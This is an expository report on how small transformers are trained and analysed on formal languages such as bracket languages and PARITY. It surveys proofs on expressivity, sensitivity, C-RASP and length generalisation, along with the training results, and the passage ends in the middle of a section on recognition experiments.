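# Small formal and artificial languages as tests of what transformers can and cannot learn

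## What a language sandbox is and how its results are read

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers train small transformers on artificial languages to find out what such networks can learn. Because the researchers write the rules, they can compare what the network does with what the rules require. Most of the languages come from theoretical computer science, and the tasks look very simple, such as matching brackets or saying whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones.

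In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) ran an early experiment with brackets. They trained a network with two layers and about 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 32,000 correctly nested strings of 2 to 50 symbols. At each position, the network had to predict every symbol that could legally come next. For example, after "[()]([", the legal continuations are "(", "[" and "]". They then tested it on strings of 76 to 126 symbols and counted a string as correct only if every prediction was right. With one kind of bracket, the network scored 100 per cent. With two kinds, it scored 93.34 per cent on strings of 76 to 100 symbols and 58.82 per cent on strings of 102 to 126.

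If errors fell independently, a network that made one wrong prediction in about two hundred would score roughly 58.82, so we can't conclude from the score that the network only half learned the rule. It might have the right rule and apply it with occasional errors, or it might have a different rule that agrees with nesting on short strings. Nobody could ask this question as precisely about ordinary text, because nobody has the full rule of English to compare against.

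### The idea of a sandbox

In *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, Liu, Makkuva and Lee use "sandbox" to mean a simple abstraction that keeps the key aspects of a problem and leaves out unnecessary detail. They note that older sciences use such abstractions too, such as the Hardy–Weinberg principle, the textbook model of an idealised population in genetics. In this report, a sandbox is a deliberately simple training task whose rules and data distribution the researcher knows and controls.

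Researchers use sandboxes mainly because they can control the data. When a large model fails on a sentence, the cause may lie in its training text, its architecture or the training procedure, and these are hard to separate. In a sandbox, the researcher can change one and hold the others fixed. Simple tasks also let mathematicians prove theorems about the same tasks that experimenters train networks on. Stress tests are easy to run because the models are small and the program that generates the data can produce as many difficult cases as the researcher wants.

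The drawback of a sandbox is that it simplifies, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Most of this work uses a single source of data, but some phenomena may require a mixture. Details that sandboxes tend to leave out, such as how a model splits text into units, can have a surprisingly large effect on training. They also see a need for a proper sandbox for pretrained models, since every model people actually use is pretrained.

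### How a transformer processes a string

A transformer works on tokens, which are usually single symbols in a sandbox and words or pieces of words in a large language model. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and usually adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

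Attention is a weighted average. At position t, it computes

output(t) = Σ a(i,t) · x(i), summing over positions i ≤ t,

where x(i) is a vector computed from position i and the weights a(i,t) add up to 1. The weights depend on content: the network compares a "query" vector from position t with a "key" vector from each position i, and turns the resulting scores into weights. One such averaging operation is an attention head, and a layer can have several.

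Attention weights have two extremes, uniform and selective. Uniform attention gives each of t positions the same weight, 1/t, which is useful for counting. Over the bits 1011 it returns an average of 3/4, and multiplying by the length gives the number of ones, 3. Selective attention, which many papers call "sparse" or "hard" attention, puts all the weight on one position. This is useful for lookup, such as finding the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed after a closing bracket. Induction heads also use lookup to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it. Real attention patterns usually lie between the two extremes.

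In next-token training, the network receives the beginning of a string and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next symbol. Because each position has access only to what precedes it, a string of 50 symbols provides about 50 predictions to train on. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard name "decoder" for a transformer of this type. An encoder usually has access to the whole string in both directions and can classify it, for example as belonging to the language or not. Theorems about decoders do not automatically hold for encoders, or vice versa.

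### The languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. For example, the rule "some number of a's, then the same number of b's" defines a language that contains aabb but not abab.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to track whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd. The machine starts in "even", switches state on every 1 and keeps its state on every 0. Reading 1011, it passes through odd, odd, even, odd. A probabilistic automaton also gives each step a probability, so it can generate strings at random.

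This two-state machine solves PARITY, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. For 1001 the answer is "even", and changing any one of the four bits makes it "odd".

A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested bracket strings, and k-Dyck has k kinds of bracket. For example, 2-Dyck contains ([]) but not ([)], even though every bracket in ([)] has a partner. The textbook method for checking such strings uses a stack, a pile that gives access only to its top item. Each opening bracket goes on the pile and comes off when its partner arrives. The height of the pile is the nesting depth, which runs 1, 2, 1, 0 through ([]). 1-Dyck is much easier, in large part because a counter can replace the stack when there is no need to remember which kind of bracket is on top.

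A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. Suppose a 1 follows a 0 with probability 0.2, and a 0 follows a 1 with probability 0.3. A chain that starts with 0 then continues as 0110 with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.042. No model can predict such a sequence with certainty, so the best it can do is assign the correct probability to each possible next symbol.

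The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages, including PARITY, need only a finite automaton. Context-free languages need a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack; the Dyck languages belong here, although a cap on nesting depth makes them regular. Context-sensitive languages, such as equal runs of a's, b's and c's, need working memory that grows with the string. The top level contains all languages that a Turing machine, the general model of a computer, can recognise. The hierarchy is a poor guide to transformers. Strobl and colleagues show that the classes of language that theorists match with transformers do not follow its levels. In experiments by Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), reported in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, small transformers learned the non-regular language of strings in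 which ones are the majority, but failed on PARITY, even though it is regular. Much also depends on how one idealises the network. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that transformers with infinitely precise numbers can simulate a Turing machine.

Researchers were running tests of this sort before transformers existed. From the early 1990s they used languages of strings like aabb and aabbcc to test recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. The best-known recurrent design, the LSTM, can act as a set of counters, which is enough for 1-Dyck, the language with one kind of bracket. Two kinds of bracket require more than counters, and Ebrahimi and colleagues list several studies in which recurrent networks did badly once the nesting got deep.

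### The recipe of an experiment

An experiment starts with a rule chosen to isolate an ability. Majority tests whether a network can pool information from the whole string, and bracket languages test whether it can track nesting.

The researcher must also decide how to generate strings, because the rule alone does not determine which ones to use. Random typing rarely produces a valid string, since only 8 of the 256 four-symbol strings over two kinds of bracket are correctly nested. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore built their 2-Dyck strings from four moves, each with probability 1/4: wrap the string in one kind of bracket, wrap it in the other, put two strings side by side, or stop. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, instead fixed the probability that the next bracket opens and set a maximum depth. Such choices affect the results. In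 the opening experiment, accuracy on the longest strings rose with more kinds of bracket, from 58.82 per cent with two to 72.38 per cent with four. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training sets for the richer languages also contained strings that used only some of the brackets, so the network was also trained on the easier languages.

The researcher then trains the network several times from different random starting weights (each start is called a seed), because one run can succeed where another fails. After that, the researcher tests the network on held-out strings, which did not occur in training. Wen and colleagues report accuracies of at least 97 per cent on brackets, but they scored only the prediction of one closing bracket per string, so their figure cannot be compared directly with the whole-string 58.82 per cent. Altabaa and colleagues correct for guessing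 with the formula (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy that guessing would achieve. On a yes-or-no task, 75 per cent correct becomes 50 per cent, well short of their pass mark of 90. For Markov chains, where there is no single right answer, the usual measure is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they are identical.

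Sometimes a complete check is possible. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020), researchers generated every string of up to 10 symbols that an LSTM trained on 2-Dyck would accept. These were exactly the 1,619 valid 2-Dyck strings within that length, counting the empty one.

Last, the researcher can examine the model's internals. The simplest way is to look at the attention weights. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as nesting depth, from the model's activations. A third is to alter those activations and see how the output changes.

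### Four questions

Four questions about a pattern are easy to confuse: whether a transformer can express it, whether the network learns it, whether what the network learned extends to longer or new strings, and whether the network represents the pattern internally in the way the researcher described it.

A pattern is expressible if some setting of a transformer's weights computes it. This is a question for proof and requires no training. The proofs deal with strings of unlimited length because, with a maximum length, every language is finite and a large enough network could store all its strings. Expressivity is a prerequisite for trainability, as Strobl and colleagues say, but it does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

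A pattern is learnable if ordinary training finds suitable weights from data. For PARITY, such weights exist under some idealisations of the transformer, yet when Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on strings of eight bits, accuracy on the training examples themselves stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent. A network that cannot fit its own training examples has an optimisation problem, whatever theorems about expressibility may hold for longer strings, so a failed run does not show that a pattern is inexpressible. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved at a given length if at least one of five seeds passes at any size of training set, so a success shows that training can find a solution but not how often it does.

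The third question is about length generalisation, which means correct behaviour on strings longer than any seen in training. Training data alone often cannot show what a network has learned. A string of 50 symbols holds at most 25 pairs of brackets, so a network that fails beyond depth 25 could still be flawless on every training string in the opening experiment, and only longer, deeper strings would reveal the failure. Altabaa and colleagues train on sizes 8 to 32 and test up to 256. For 1-Dyck without a depth limit, they tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five seeds each, and only one combination had a seed that kept working up to size 256. Yet a simple counting solution exists, and theory based on C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting, predicts that the task should be easy.

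Test strings can also be new in ways other than length. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* kept lengths between 2 and 100 while increasing the nesting depth, which separates the effect of depth from the effect of length. The opening experiment mixes the two. The bracket test in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) uses strings whose structure never occurred in training, with 20 kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10.

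The fourth question is the one on which I would expect a reader to be most easily misled, because the pictures are so persuasive.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found an attention head in the second layer of their network in which each closing bracket put its highest weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, the item that a stack would have on top. They concluded that the network computes much as a stack automaton does. But in the same paper, a second version of the network, without a special starting symbol, showed almost none of this pattern even though it was close to perfect on 2-Dyck strings of 40 to 50 symbols.

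Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks from 40 random starts and compared their attention patterns on the same bracket string. The patterns varied by 2.20 to 2.27 on the team's measure, nearly as much as the 2.85 expected by chance. The researchers also proved that a transformer with uniform attention, which weights every bracket equally, can generate bracket strings of any length. Good performance on brackets is therefore weak evidence that a network contains a stack, and a stack-like attention pattern found in one network may not appear in another.

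A related difficulty is that a probe may recover the nesting depth from a model's activations even if the model never uses it later in the computation. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) addresses this with two-layer networks and 20 kinds of bracket. The bracket rule determines the depth and the top of the stack at every position, so the researchers can check the probe's output against the correct values. They can then intervene on the activations to test whether the model's predictions depend on that information.

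## Proofs about what transformers can represent and extend

Some proofs show that transformers cannot solve PARITY, and others show that they can. These results are consistent because the proofs idealise attention differently. The difficulty in every case is that flipping any bit changes the answer to PARITY, but attention takes an average, and one bit of a long string has little effect on the average.

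### The influence of a single bit

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved the earliest limits. He started with the strictest form of hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that for any such transformer, a small fraction of the input bits can be fixed so that they draw the heads' attention. The output then depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong about one of the two strings. A similar argument shows that these transformers cannot recognize bracket languages, even 1-Dyck.

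Trained transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. If the attention scores lie between −A and A, no position in a string of length n can receive a weight above roughly exp(2A)/n. Changing one symbol therefore changes what the other positions receive from it by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. If every operation in the network is smooth, meaning that a small change in its input causes at most a proportionally small change in its output, a fixed number of layers can multiply this amount by at most a constant. Two long strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but the network produces almost the same output for both, so its probability for the right answer must approach one half as strings get longer.

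This result limits how confident a network can be, but it doesn't show that accuracy is limited. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 is barely confident, yet it still makes no mistakes. Hahn pointed out that proving equally strong limits on accuracy under soft attention would settle a major open problem in the theory of computation.

### A transformer that solves PARITY

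In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes PARITY with perfect accuracy at every length. The network gives its answer at a special token placed before the string, at position 0. Let n be the number of tokens, including the special token, and k the number of 1s.

In the first layer, a head with uniform attention computes k/n, the share of ones, at every position. The position encoding supplies i/n at position i. The feed-forward network compares these two numbers and marks the one position where they are equal, which is position k. The network then only has to work out whether the mark is on an odd position. In the second layer, one head puts more weight on odd positions and another puts more on even positions, and the network subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's.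 When n is even, this gives

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²,

where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly each head favours its positions. A positive s means "odd".

For the string 101, n is 4 and k is 2, so the mark is on an even position. With c = 1, s is about −0.095, and the network gives "odd" a probability of 0.476, so it correctly favors "even", but only slightly. For a string of 999 bits, s shrinks to about 0.0000015 in size, and the probability of the right answer is 0.5000004. A computer that stores this probability as an ordinary 16-bit number would round it to exactly one half.

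When Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence fell as the strings got longer, as Hahn's result predicts. They restored the confidence with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed spread. Applied to the pair (s, −s), it returns numbers of the same size no matter how small s is. Hahn's proof does not cover layer normalisation because it is not smooth near zero. In practice, programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the confidence fade again.

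Later work removed some of the special features. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer construction that needs no layer normalisation and also works for decoders. Its position encoding, unlike i/n, does not depend on the length of the string. The paper also proves that one layer is never enough.

Although transformers can express PARITY, Chiang and Cholak could not train networks with the same layers, heads and position encoding as their hand-built one to learn it under any of the many settings they tried. To see why, they varied a single weight in their hand-built network, the one that computes k/n. The error was zero at the weight's correct value of 1, but it oscillated so rapidly on either side that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, would struggle to recover the solution even from very close by.

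Attention's averaging can hurt performance even on a task that depends on a single bit. Chiang and Cholak trained networks to report whether the first bit of a string is 1. Networks trained on 10-bit strings did barely better than chance on 1,000-bit strings, because the extra positions diluted the weight on the first one. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, which sharpens attention as the string grows, eliminated the problem.

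### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the trouble with that single weight is general, not a quirk of one construction. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string whose flipping would change the correct answer, averaged over all strings of length n.

For PARITY on n bits, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. Majority, which is true when more than half the bits are ones, has a lower average sensitivity. With three bits, no single flip changes the majority in 000 or 111, and exactly two flips do in each of the other six strings. The average is 12/8, or 1.5, compared with 3 for PARITY. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like the square root of n, so at 101 bits it is about 8, compared with 101 for PARITY.

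Hahn and Rofin then considered shifting all the weights of a trained network by a tiny amount in a random direction. They defined sharpness as the average squared change in the output, on a scale where the two answers are +1 and −1. They proved that for a network that is wide compared with its depth, the sharpness on long enough strings is at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by n, however small the shift. For PARITY this ratio is 1, the same change as if every output became 0, halfway between odd and even. For majority it is about 0.08 at 101 bits and falls towards zero as strings grow, so the theorem gives no reason to expect majority to be hard to learn.

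The reason is that each bit has only 1/n influence, so the network has to amplify it to produce a definite answer, either with large weights or with a large scaling factor in layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin proved that for PARITY the required amplification grows with the length of the string. A small change in the weights disturbs the amplification, and most of the sensitivity disappears. This also explains why length generalisation fails, since weights that are slightly off may work at the training length but on average will fail once strings get long enough.

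To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on PARITY, majority and two less sensitive functions, with each encoder trained on inputs of a single length between 4 and 30 bits. They repeated each setting from ten random starts and discarded the runs that did not converge. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the training error dropped to zero.

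Those successful runs show that PARITY can be learned at short, fixed lengths in some set-ups, even though Altabaa and colleagues could not get their networks to fit it on eight bits. The theory predicts that solutions become harder to find as strings get longer. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorems apply to encoders with single-valued outputs, in the limit of very long strings, and that they describe the shape of the error around a solution rather than the path that training takes. It is a plausible inference that training misses sharp solutions, and their experiments support it.

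The preference for low sensitivity also appears when the training data fit more than one function. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin assigned random answers to all 1,024 ten-bit strings and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The networks learned functions less sensitive than the true one, and the difference was larger when they were trained on fewer strings.

### Simulating an automaton with few layers

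PARITY is an example of state tracking, the problem of keeping a system's current state up to date through a series of changes. A finite automaton reads T symbols in T steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer processes all positions at once and has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than T.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a depth that grows like the logarithm of the input length. It can do this by combining the changes that symbols make to the state, instead of following the state one symbol at a time. For PARITY, 1 means "swap the state" and 0 means "keep the state". In the string 1011, the first pair, 10, combines to "swap", and the second pair, 11, combines to "keep". Together these give "swap", which turns the starting state "even" into "odd". The network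 can combine all the pairs in parallel, so each round halves the number of pieces, and a string of 100 symbols needs seven rounds.

Many automata can be simulated even faster, with a depth that does not grow with the length of the string. For PARITY, a single layer can use uniform attention to count the ones in every prefix simultaneously, then use its feed-forward network to convert each count into "odd" or "even". This doesn't contradict the proof that one layer is never enough, because the feed-forward network here has to get wider as the strings get longer, to store an answer for every possible count.

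The general result rests on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem from algebra, which shows that automata can be broken into simple components, much as whole numbers can be factored into primes. If an automaton is solvable, meaning that it breaks down into counters that wrap around (as a clock does) and memory cells that a symbol can reset, then a transformer of fixed depth can simulate it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether transformers learn these shortcuts in training. They trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols and requiring the correct state at every position. For every automaton, including PARITY, the best network got more than 99 per cent of new strings of the same length right. The contrast with the failures above is less surprising because the figure is the best of 20 runs and training was unstable. Every training string also came with the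 correct answers for all its prefixes, including very short ones, which probably made PARITY much easier to learn.

The transformers' accuracy fell sharply on strings longer than 100 symbols, while an LSTM's remained perfect. On PARITY, their accuracy also fell when the test strings had the training length but a different share of ones. About half the bits in training were ones, so almost every string contained between 35 and 65 of them. The transformers made more errors on counts that were rare in training, as one would expect if they counted the ones and then looked up whether the count was odd. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect.

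### Permutations of five objects

Some automata do not break down into counters and resettable cells. The standard example is a shuffle of five cups. Each symbol in the string stands for a rearrangement, and the task is to say where every cup ends up. The order of the rearrangements matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives BCADE, while the opposite order gives CABDE. Order also matters with three or four cups, but those shuffles still reduce to counters, which is impossible with five.

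Divide and conquer still works, because one can combine rearrangements in pairs, but its depth grows with the length of the string. Whether a fixed depth could be enough depends on a question about circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. NC¹ is the class that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with ordinary two-input gates. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most theorists believe NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

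David Barrington showed in 1986 that the five-object shuffle is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Building on his result, Liu and colleagues proved that no fixed-depth transformer can track the shuffle at all lengths unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, which has not been ruled out. They assume that the transformer's width grows at most polynomially with the length and that it stores its numbers with logarithmically many digits.

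It also doesn't conflict with the training results for the 19 automata, which included the five-object shuffle. A string of 100 symbols needs only seven rounds of pairing, and the deepest networks had 16 layers. The more complex automata needed deeper networks, as the theory would suggest.

### Written intermediate steps

The limits change if the network can write intermediate results before it answers, known as using a scratchpad or chain of thought. In the cup task, it can write the arrangement after every swap. Each new arrangement depends only on the last one and the next swap, so the network can find it with a simple lookup. Because the network runs once for every symbol it writes, the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the task, and the limit imposed by fixed depth no longer applies. Chiang and Cholak mention earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing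 machine if they can write for an unlimited number of steps.

A scratchpad also helps with PARITY, and more computation alone cannot explain why, because transformers can already express PARITY without one. Hahn and Rofin explain the benefit by sensitivity. If the network writes the running parity after each bit, so that 1011 gives 1, 1, 0, 1, each new symbol depends only on the previous written symbol and the current bit. Each step therefore has constant sensitivity, and their theorem no longer implies that the solution must be sharp. When they trained networks this way, sharpness stayed low even on strings of around 300 bits. Liu and colleagues combined a scratchpad with attention that favours recent positions, and their transformers stayed accurate on strings longer than those in training.

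According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), the same reasoning applies to other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, such as multiplication and finding a median. Both tasks are in TC⁰, so circuit theory alone gives no reason to expect transformers to have trouble with them.

### C-RASP

None of this yet gives a simple test of which tasks a transformer will extend to longer strings. The leading candidate for such a test is C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). A C-RASP program is a list of definitions, each of which gives a value at every position of the string. A definition can do one of the following:

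- check which symbol stands at the position;
- combine earlier true-or-false values with "and" and "not";
- count the positions so far at which an earlier condition was true;
- add or subtract such counts and compare the result with a fixed number.

The program accepts a string if its last definition is true at the last position.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for brackets with a maximum nesting depth of four. Without the maximum, it becomes a program for 1-Dyck:

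```
depth(i)      = number of "(" up to i, minus number of ")" up to i
negative(i)   = depth(i) < 0
violations(i) = number of positions up to i where negative is true
accept(i)     = depth(i) = 0 and violations(i) = 0
```

The table shows a run on two strings of four brackets.

| String | Depth after each symbol | Violations so far | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |
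|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no |

Both strings end at depth zero, because each has two opening and two closing brackets. The second string is invalid because its third symbol is a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket before it. A program that checked only the final depth would accept the second string.

C-RASP's operations are close to what attention does well. Uniform attention at position i returns each count divided by i. Because the counts of opening and closing brackets have the same divisor, the network can compare the two averages directly to find out which count is larger, whatever the string's length. Counting the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones takes a second round, which uses the results of the first and corresponds to a second layer. C-RASP has no operation for the remainder after division by two, and no C-RASP program solves PARITY at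 all lengths.

1-Dyck was impossible under Hahn's strict hard attention. A head that reads a single position cannot take an average, and this program needs averages.

### The length-generalisation theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connected such programs to learning. They imagine an ideal training procedure. For each length n, it considers the transformers that can read strings of up to n symbols and that agree with the target rule on every string of up to n/2 symbols, and it picks one that is almost as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that links distant positions based only on where they are.

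They then prove that the procedure always succeeds beyond some length N₀ if the target rule meets a condition. A single idealised network, which they call a Limit Transformer, must be able to compute the rule at all lengths, using positions only in ways that repeat periodically or depend on nearby symbols. Any rule with a C-RASP program meets this condition. For such a rule, if n is 200 and exceeds N₀, a transformer chosen for its behaviour on strings of up to 100 symbols is also right on every string of up to 200.

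The proof works because the transformers within a given cap on the simplicity score carry out only finitely many different algorithms, even though there are infinitely many such transformers. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a failure of each one, only correct algorithms remain.

Unlike this procedure, real training cannot cover every string, since there are more than two thousand trillion bit strings of up to 51 symbols. Gradient descent also does not search for the simplest network that fits, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the penalty on far-apart positions small. They also require the network to treat a string the same way wherever it appears in a longer text, and they multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the length, as Chiang and Cholak did. *Barriers to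 Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying transformer decoders and likewise states that its guarantees hold under an idealised model of learning.

Huang and colleagues also trained real transformers on a range of algorithmic tasks and formal languages, and the theory correctly predicted both the successes and the failures at longer lengths. If a task has a C-RASP program, the theorem guarantees success, but only for the ideal procedure. Transformers trained in the ordinary way usually fail when nobody can find a program or when someone proves that none exists, but this is an empirical regularity, and no theorem shows that they must fail. Even for the ideal procedure, the lack of a C-RASP program does not strictly rule out success, because Huang and colleagues did not prove that C-RASP covers everything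 a Limit Transformer can do.

Predictions of success can also fail in practice. 1-Dyck has the short program above, yet almost none of the networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it kept working up to the longest test strings. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not say how large N₀ is and does not describe ordinary training. But the theory needs bounds on N₀, because without them any such failure could be consistent with it.

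### Bounds on the length of training strings

Yang and colleagues asked how long the training strings must be. If a learner knows that the rule is a C-RASP program of at most a certain size, there are finitely many possible programs, so strings up to some length are enough to tell them all apart. They proved that no algorithm can compute a bound on that length, even for programs that nest counting only two deep, as the program for 1-Dyck does.

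The proof relies on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Let the number of x's in a string stand for the value of an unknown x, and treat y and z likewise. A C-RASP program can check whether the counts satisfy x + y = z and, with a suitable arrangement of the symbols, whether x · y = z. These checks can be combined to express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, so that the program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If a bound on the length were computable, an algorithm could decide whether any equation has a solution by testing every string up to the bound, so no such bound is computable.

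This is a worst-case result about programs designed to be awkward, and it implies nothing specific about 1-Dyck. The results are also more favorable for transformers that compute with fixed-precision numbers, as real computers do. Yang and colleagues showed that these transformers correspond to a restricted version of C-RASP, in which programs can add counts but not subtract them. For this version, strings of length exponential in the program's size are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary.

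*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used bounds of this kind to address a mismatch between theory and experiment. The mismatch concerns PARITY restricted to strings with at most k ones, with any number of zeros in between. For every fixed k, a C-RASP program can solve this task by listing the permitted counts, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings. In experiments, they fail to do so even when k is only 50.

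Zetzsche and colleagues argue that success in the limit may require an enormous number of examples. Earlier bounds on the number of training strings were doubly exponential in the size of the program. They reduced this to a single exponential by considering only strings with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated a million times, then b". For restricted PARITY, they describe a program whose size grows polynomially with k, which gives a bound exponential in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k ones only has to store the number k, which takes about log k digits, so its bound is polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers extended to longer strings much better on tasks of this second kind than on restricted PARITY.

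I read this as a promising explanation but not a proof. The bounds show how many examples are enough, not that restricted PARITY needs exponentially many. They also apply to an ideal learner that checks every possible program, which gradient descent does not do.

### Context-free languages

Programming languages and much of natural-language grammar require more than counting, because phrases contain other phrases of different kinds. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) worked out what a transformer would need to recognise every context-free language. A fixed-depth transformer cannot recognise even all regular languages unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, since tracking five cups is a regular task. So they let the transformer run the same block of layers repeatedly (looping) and use blank tokens after the string as working space (padding).

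Their method resembles the pairing of symbols above. To check whether a stretch of text forms a phrase, the network divides it into parts and checks them in parallel. If the parts are always roughly equal in size, the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the length N. To keep them roughly equal, the network must sometimes cut a piece out of the middle, so it also has to handle phrases with a gap. A phrase with a gap has four endpoints, so there are about N⁴ possibilities, each with about N² ways to place a further cut.

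The resulting transformer needs on the order of N⁶ blank tokens. Ignoring constant factors, that is a trillion for a string of 100 symbols, which is impractical. Jerad and colleagues showed that if every string has at most one grammatical analysis, N³ tokens are enough, or about a million for the same string, with somewhat more looping. They also trained transformers with looping and padding, which were 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than fixed-depth transformers on harder languages such as 2-Dyck and palindromes.

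### Finite models and realistic lengths

Nearly all of these theorems concern strings of unlimited length. Hahn pointed out that for any maximum length, one can construct a transformer that solves PARITY perfectly up to that length, although it may need more heads, more layers or larger weights as the maximum rises. He concluded that his theorems do not necessarily imply practical limits on real language systems.

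The constants in the proofs can matter as much as the growth rates. Hahn's argument limits the attention weight on a single position to roughly exp(2A)/n, where n is the string's length and attention scores range from −A to A. If A is 5, exp(2A) is about 22,000, so the limit for a string of 1,000 symbols is about 22. Attention weights can never exceed 1, so the bound restricts nothing until strings are longer than about 22,000 symbols.

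The circuit limit also matters only for very long strings. Pairing reduces a string of four billion symbols to a single result in 32 rounds, and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. Each round may take more than one layer, but a model of this depth could still in principle track five cups through strings far longer than most texts. If it fails on a few dozen swaps, the cause is probably its training rather than the circuit limit, which rests on the assumption that TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

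Proofs that transformers can succeed may also not apply to real models. If a guarantee holds only from some unknown length N₀ onward, N₀ may be longer than any string the model will ever read. A hand-built solution may depend on numerical differences too small for a computer to store.

Natural language may also be less demanding than the formal languages. People struggle to follow sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, and they seldom produce them. Hahn suggests that this may be one reason transformers handle language well despite the limits he proved, because a model that cannot track unlimited nesting loses little if deep nesting is rare in the text it reads.

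## Training experiments on recognising and extending patterns

The proofs above mostly concern ideal learners or weights chosen by hand. To find out what ordinary training produces, researchers usually train a network on short strings and test it on longer ones. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal did this for 27 languages in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020). Their transformers had at most four layers and vectors of at most 32 numbers, partly to stop them memorising the training set. For most languages, they trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. As in the bracket experiment of Ebrahimi and colleagues, the network had to predict every legal next symbol without a mistake anywhere in the string.

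### Counting and periodicity

Some of the languages require only counters. One of them, Shuffle-2, has two kinds of bracket that must each balance but may cross, so that ([)] is valid. Another consists of equal runs of a's, b's and c's. Transformers got every string right at the training lengths, but beyond them the scores depended on how the network received information about position:

| Accuracy on strings of 101–150 symbols (%) | Shuffle-2 | Boolean expressions | Equal runs of a, b, c |
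|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 93.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Transformer, absolute position encoding | 63.3 | 51.3 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, relative position encoding | 3.8 | 68.4 | 22.0 |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.8 |

A network without position encoding still has some information about order, because each position can access only the symbols before it. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the other networks failed because longer strings contain position vectors that never occurred in training.

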